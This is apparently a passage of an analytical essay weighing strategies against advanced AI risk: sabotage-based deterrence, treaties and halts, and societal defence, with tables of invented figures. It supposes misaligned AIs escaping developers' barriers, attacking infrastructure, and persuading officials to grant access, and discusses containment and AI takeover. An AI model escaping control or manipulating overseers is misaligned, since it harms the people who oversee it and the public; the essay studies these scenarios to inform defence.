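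Their main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, in which AIs design their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that automation will increase gradually, with no obvious moment to attack, and that superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is also hard to see.

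Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not require an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

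Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would progress more slowly.

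Governments may not dare to carry out a threat to attack a rival's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless computing, though they think one might if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves.

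The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

In this formula, p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, then V is about 120 when p is 90 percent, but 9,100 when p is 10 percent. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking much less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate and a country that waits is no longer safe. If the winner's AI is misaligned, both sides are ruined.

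Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It threatens to disable a project before it is finished, so the formula mainly implies that sabotage has to come early. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor than an AI's abilities. That would look a lot like enforcing a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will develop into verified agreements, while Scher and colleagues would start with an agreement and reserve disruption for countries that break it. The two plans differ more in whether threats or a treaty should come first than in their outcome.

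Sabotage is a form of prevention. It might stop a government from building a dangerous AI, but it would not protect people from one that had escaped.

### Protect people and slow AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin recommends both defence and several kinds of prevention. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, because people would have longer to prepare. He believes the least intrusive way to slow its development is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He insists that the treaty should not exempt the military, because he regards people close to the armed forces as the main source of risk.

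He opposes building one dominant AI, even with good intentions. He also worries about general hostility to open models, since other people need AI good enough to keep up with the leader. But he doesn't think releasing a model openly justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

Buterin would make potential victims harder to harm where possible, instead of trying to catch every attacker. This is the only recommendation on Buterin's list that Kokotajlo thought he might disagree with. Kokotajlo would also choose protection if both were possible, but he would decide case by case. His comparison with murder suggests this is because he thinks people sometimes have to catch the attackers.

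One way to divide the effort is to compare the number of possible attackers with the number of people who need protection. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so watching them should cost far less than defending billions of people from what they might build. Once anyone can download a model, there may be thousands of attackers in dozens of countries, and repairing the software they would attack becomes the better choice. Air filters similarly make sense against airborne disease because nobody can watch every laboratory or bat that could start an outbreak.

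Kokotajlo shares Buterin's dislike of a single dominant AI. He wants international coordination to govern AI, with about as much central power as the United Nations Security Council. Noah Weinberger, another participant in the discussion, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and he expected smaller groups of countries to make agreements instead. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by starting with an executive council of only two members, the United States and China, although each could presumably still block the other.

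### Which things should be resilient?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States build resilience to the arrival of human-level AI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win a race or slow AI down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a selfish reason to agree. He argues that countries compete over the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles disruption well has an advantage.

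Mazarr expects AI to become superhuman unevenly and in many small steps. On that view, the main danger is a growing series of separate threats, such as a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and bombing another country's data centres would not remove it. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep roughly level and spend heavily on protecting society. If superintelligence came suddenly, this plan would leave much less time to respond than an early halt would.

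"Resilience" covers two different things here. Mazarr wants secure infrastructure and trained citizens, but he also wants governments to hide, disperse and harden the computers that run AI, so that no enemy could destroy them in a surprise attack. Hiding and hardening data centres has drawbacks that protecting a hospital does not. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage deters nobody if they can survive it. Scher and colleagues need inspectors to know where the chips are. And if the AI in a hidden, hardened data centre turned out to be misaligned, its own country would find it harder to switch off.

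### An illustrative model

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the best division of effort depends on the kind of attacker people expect. In this example, the futures in which an AI attacks fall into three types, each equally deadly without defences. One defence programme is assumed to work well against limited attackers but not at all against the strongest.

| Attacker | Risk that defence removes | Hopeful forecast: share of futures | Cut in total risk | Gloomy forecast: share of futures | Cut in total risk |
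|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 60% | 50% | 30 points | 10% | 6 points |
| Moderately superhuman | 20% | 30% | 6 points | 20% | 4 points |
| Far superhuman | 0% | 20% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| All | | 100% | **36%** | 100% | **10%** |

The same filters and software repairs remove 36 percent of the risk in the optimistic forecast and 10 percent in the pessimistic one. Buterin and MIRI could therefore agree on how well each filter works and still disagree on whether to buy it.

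Defence can be more valuable under a gloomy forecast, even if it reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent. Cutting that by 36 percent would remove about 3 percentage points. If the chance is 90 percent, close to what MIRI's leaders believe, a cut of only 10 percent would remove 9 points. A pessimist might still have a better use for the money, but would be wrong to call the benefit negligible.

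The model overstates the value of defence in one respect. It treats the three kinds of attacker as alternatives, but the same world might face a limited attacker first and a far superhuman one later. Suppose a limited AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if people survive that, a far superhuman one has a 20 percent chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Defence that removes 60 percent of the first danger lowers the total to about 23 percent, a relative cut of only 17 percent.

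It also leaves out the ways defence can backfire. These matter more in the pessimistic forecast, where defence does less good and a smaller harm could cancel it out.

### Adding cost

Total benefits don't show where the next billion pounds should go, because the cheapest and most useful work is usually done first. The table below splits the same defence programme into three equal payments and compares it with an equally expensive programme of prevention and alignment. The figures are again invented, and they ignore overlap between the programmes.

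| Payment | Defence, hopeful forecast | Defence, gloomy forecast | Prevention and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First billion | 20 points | 5.6 points | 12 points |
| Second billion | 10 points | 2.8 points | 9 points |
| Third billion | 6 points | 1.7 points | 7 points |

Under the hopeful forecast, the best way to divide three billion pounds is to spend two billion on defence and one billion on prevention, which would cut the risk by 42 points. Spending it all on defence would cut the risk by 36 points, and spending it all on prevention would cut it by 28. Under the gloomy forecast, all three billion should go to prevention. MIRI's priorities would then be right for someone who shares its expectations, even though the defences do some good.

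The answer also depends on how much of the work others have already paid for, which is what funders mean when they ask whether a problem is neglected. If governments have already spent the first two billion on defence, the next billion removes only 6 points even in the hopeful forecast, half as much as the first billion spent on prevention.

Containment competes with defence more directly, because both work best against weaker attackers. Suppose developers' barriers stop half the limited AIs and a fifth of the moderately superhuman ones. In the hopeful forecast, the total risk falls from 100 points to 69. Defence then removes only about 20 points instead of 36, because fewer of the attackers it can handle escape. Except in the case of open-weight models, this is a reason to make developers pay for good barriers before asking every school to prepare for an escape.

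No one person decides how the whole budget is divided. Developers must pay for their own barriers, governments must negotiate a halt and building owners must install filters. A charity might do more by testing a barrier or drafting a safety rule than by trying to fund either.

### How much is time worth?

A measure that can't stop a far superhuman AI may still be useful if it delays one. Suppose that two extra years would let alignment researchers reduce the danger from such an AI by a tenth each year, or 19 percent in all. The delay would matter most to people who fear an overwhelming superintelligence. Adding it to the defence programme would raise the total reduction in danger from 10 to about 23 percent in the gloomy forecast, and from 36 to about 40 percent in the hopeful one.

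Defence doesn't automatically provide that time. An air filter in a school, for example, doesn't slow anyone's training run. Secure software might gain time indirectly, if careful developers no longer felt they had to hurry to build a stronger model for defenders. A halt gains time much more directly, and containment can also gain time if it reveals a dangerous AI early enough to persuade people to stop.

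Time also improves defence. If a two-year halt let defenders raise their success from 60 to 80 percent against limited attackers and from 20 to 40 percent against moderately superhuman ones, the cut in the hopeful forecast would rise from 36 to 52 percent. This is consistent with Buterin's support for slowing AI. Scher and colleagues present defence as an inadequate substitute for a halt, but defenders could make good use of the years a halt provides.

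### Is defence neglected?

Barten and Martin listed possible defences in July 2025, but doubted that AI safety researchers should work on many of them. Computer security and biosecurity already have specialists, who know more about those fields and will use AI whenever it helps them.

Four months later, Barten (2025) was more encouraging in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to a RAND paper which suggested that practical safeguards might hold against any superintelligence. Barten thought the RAND paper was far too optimistic, because people had already got past several of the safeguards it recommended. Stuxnet, for example, reached computers with no internet connection. Barten also doubted that anyone could protect every weapon, water supply and self-driving car before a fast-improving AI arrived, or that many governments would try while so few people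 took the danger seriously.

But measures that stop an attack itself would work whoever was behind it, an advantage that alignment lacks. Even if one company learns to align its AI, a criminal can still remove the safeguards from an open model, and a government can still order an obedient AI to attack. Barten wanted to give fewer people access to dangerous weapons and the controls of vital infrastructure, and to require more people to agree before anyone could use them. If four officials had to agree and an AI had a 30 percent chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all four would be less than 1 percent, provided that it couldn't use one of them to win over the rest.

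The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a large field can still neglect a particular job. A bank's security staff may work hard to prevent fraud without asking whether the bank could operate for a month after a superhuman attacker had entered its systems. Biologists who prepare for influenza may have no reason to plan for a dozen engineered viruses at once. A funder needs to know how many people are working on those specific tasks, because the total size of the profession is a poor guide to that number.

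Some money has gone specifically to defensive technology, though the example 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 was small. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a programme inspired by Buterin's writing. It offered founders living expenses for 12 weeks and might then invest $250,000 in their companies. That could pay for a prototype of a better air monitor, but not for installing one in every railway station. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that moving a leading AI project underground to protect it from attack would bring its total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

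### Projects that serve more than one plan

Some work would be useful whichever forecast is right. This table gives judgements of how each project would affect the three main plans.

| Project | A halt | Deterrence by sabotage | Defence in the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that securely report their location and use | Shows whether developers keep to the limits | Shows which projects might be dangerous | Provides methods for securing other vital hardware |
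| Inspection of AI developers | Finds violations | Makes a mistaken attack less likely | Tells defenders what abilities to prepare for |
| Secure software in hospitals and power grids | Protects people if the halt fails | Limits the damage if sabotage leads to a wider conflict | Blocks many attacks directly |
| Clean air and stockpiles of masks | Protects people if the halt fails | Has little effect | Slows airborne diseases, including natural ones |
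| Hidden and hardened AI data centres | Makes inspection harder | Removes the threat | Protects them from enemies, but makes a misaligned AI harder to stop |

Secure hardware has the widest support. Buterin points out that much of the technology needed to protect critical computers would also help to verify a treaty on chips. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips so that inspectors can allow more safe uses with fewer visits, and Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to report their location to stop terrorists from smuggling them. Even people who expect defences such as air filters to fail therefore have reason to fund this work.

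It is also more urgent than its place in a budget might suggest. Scher and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds unmonitored chips and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Filters and software repairs also take years to install, but starting late does not make the remaining work harder in the same way.
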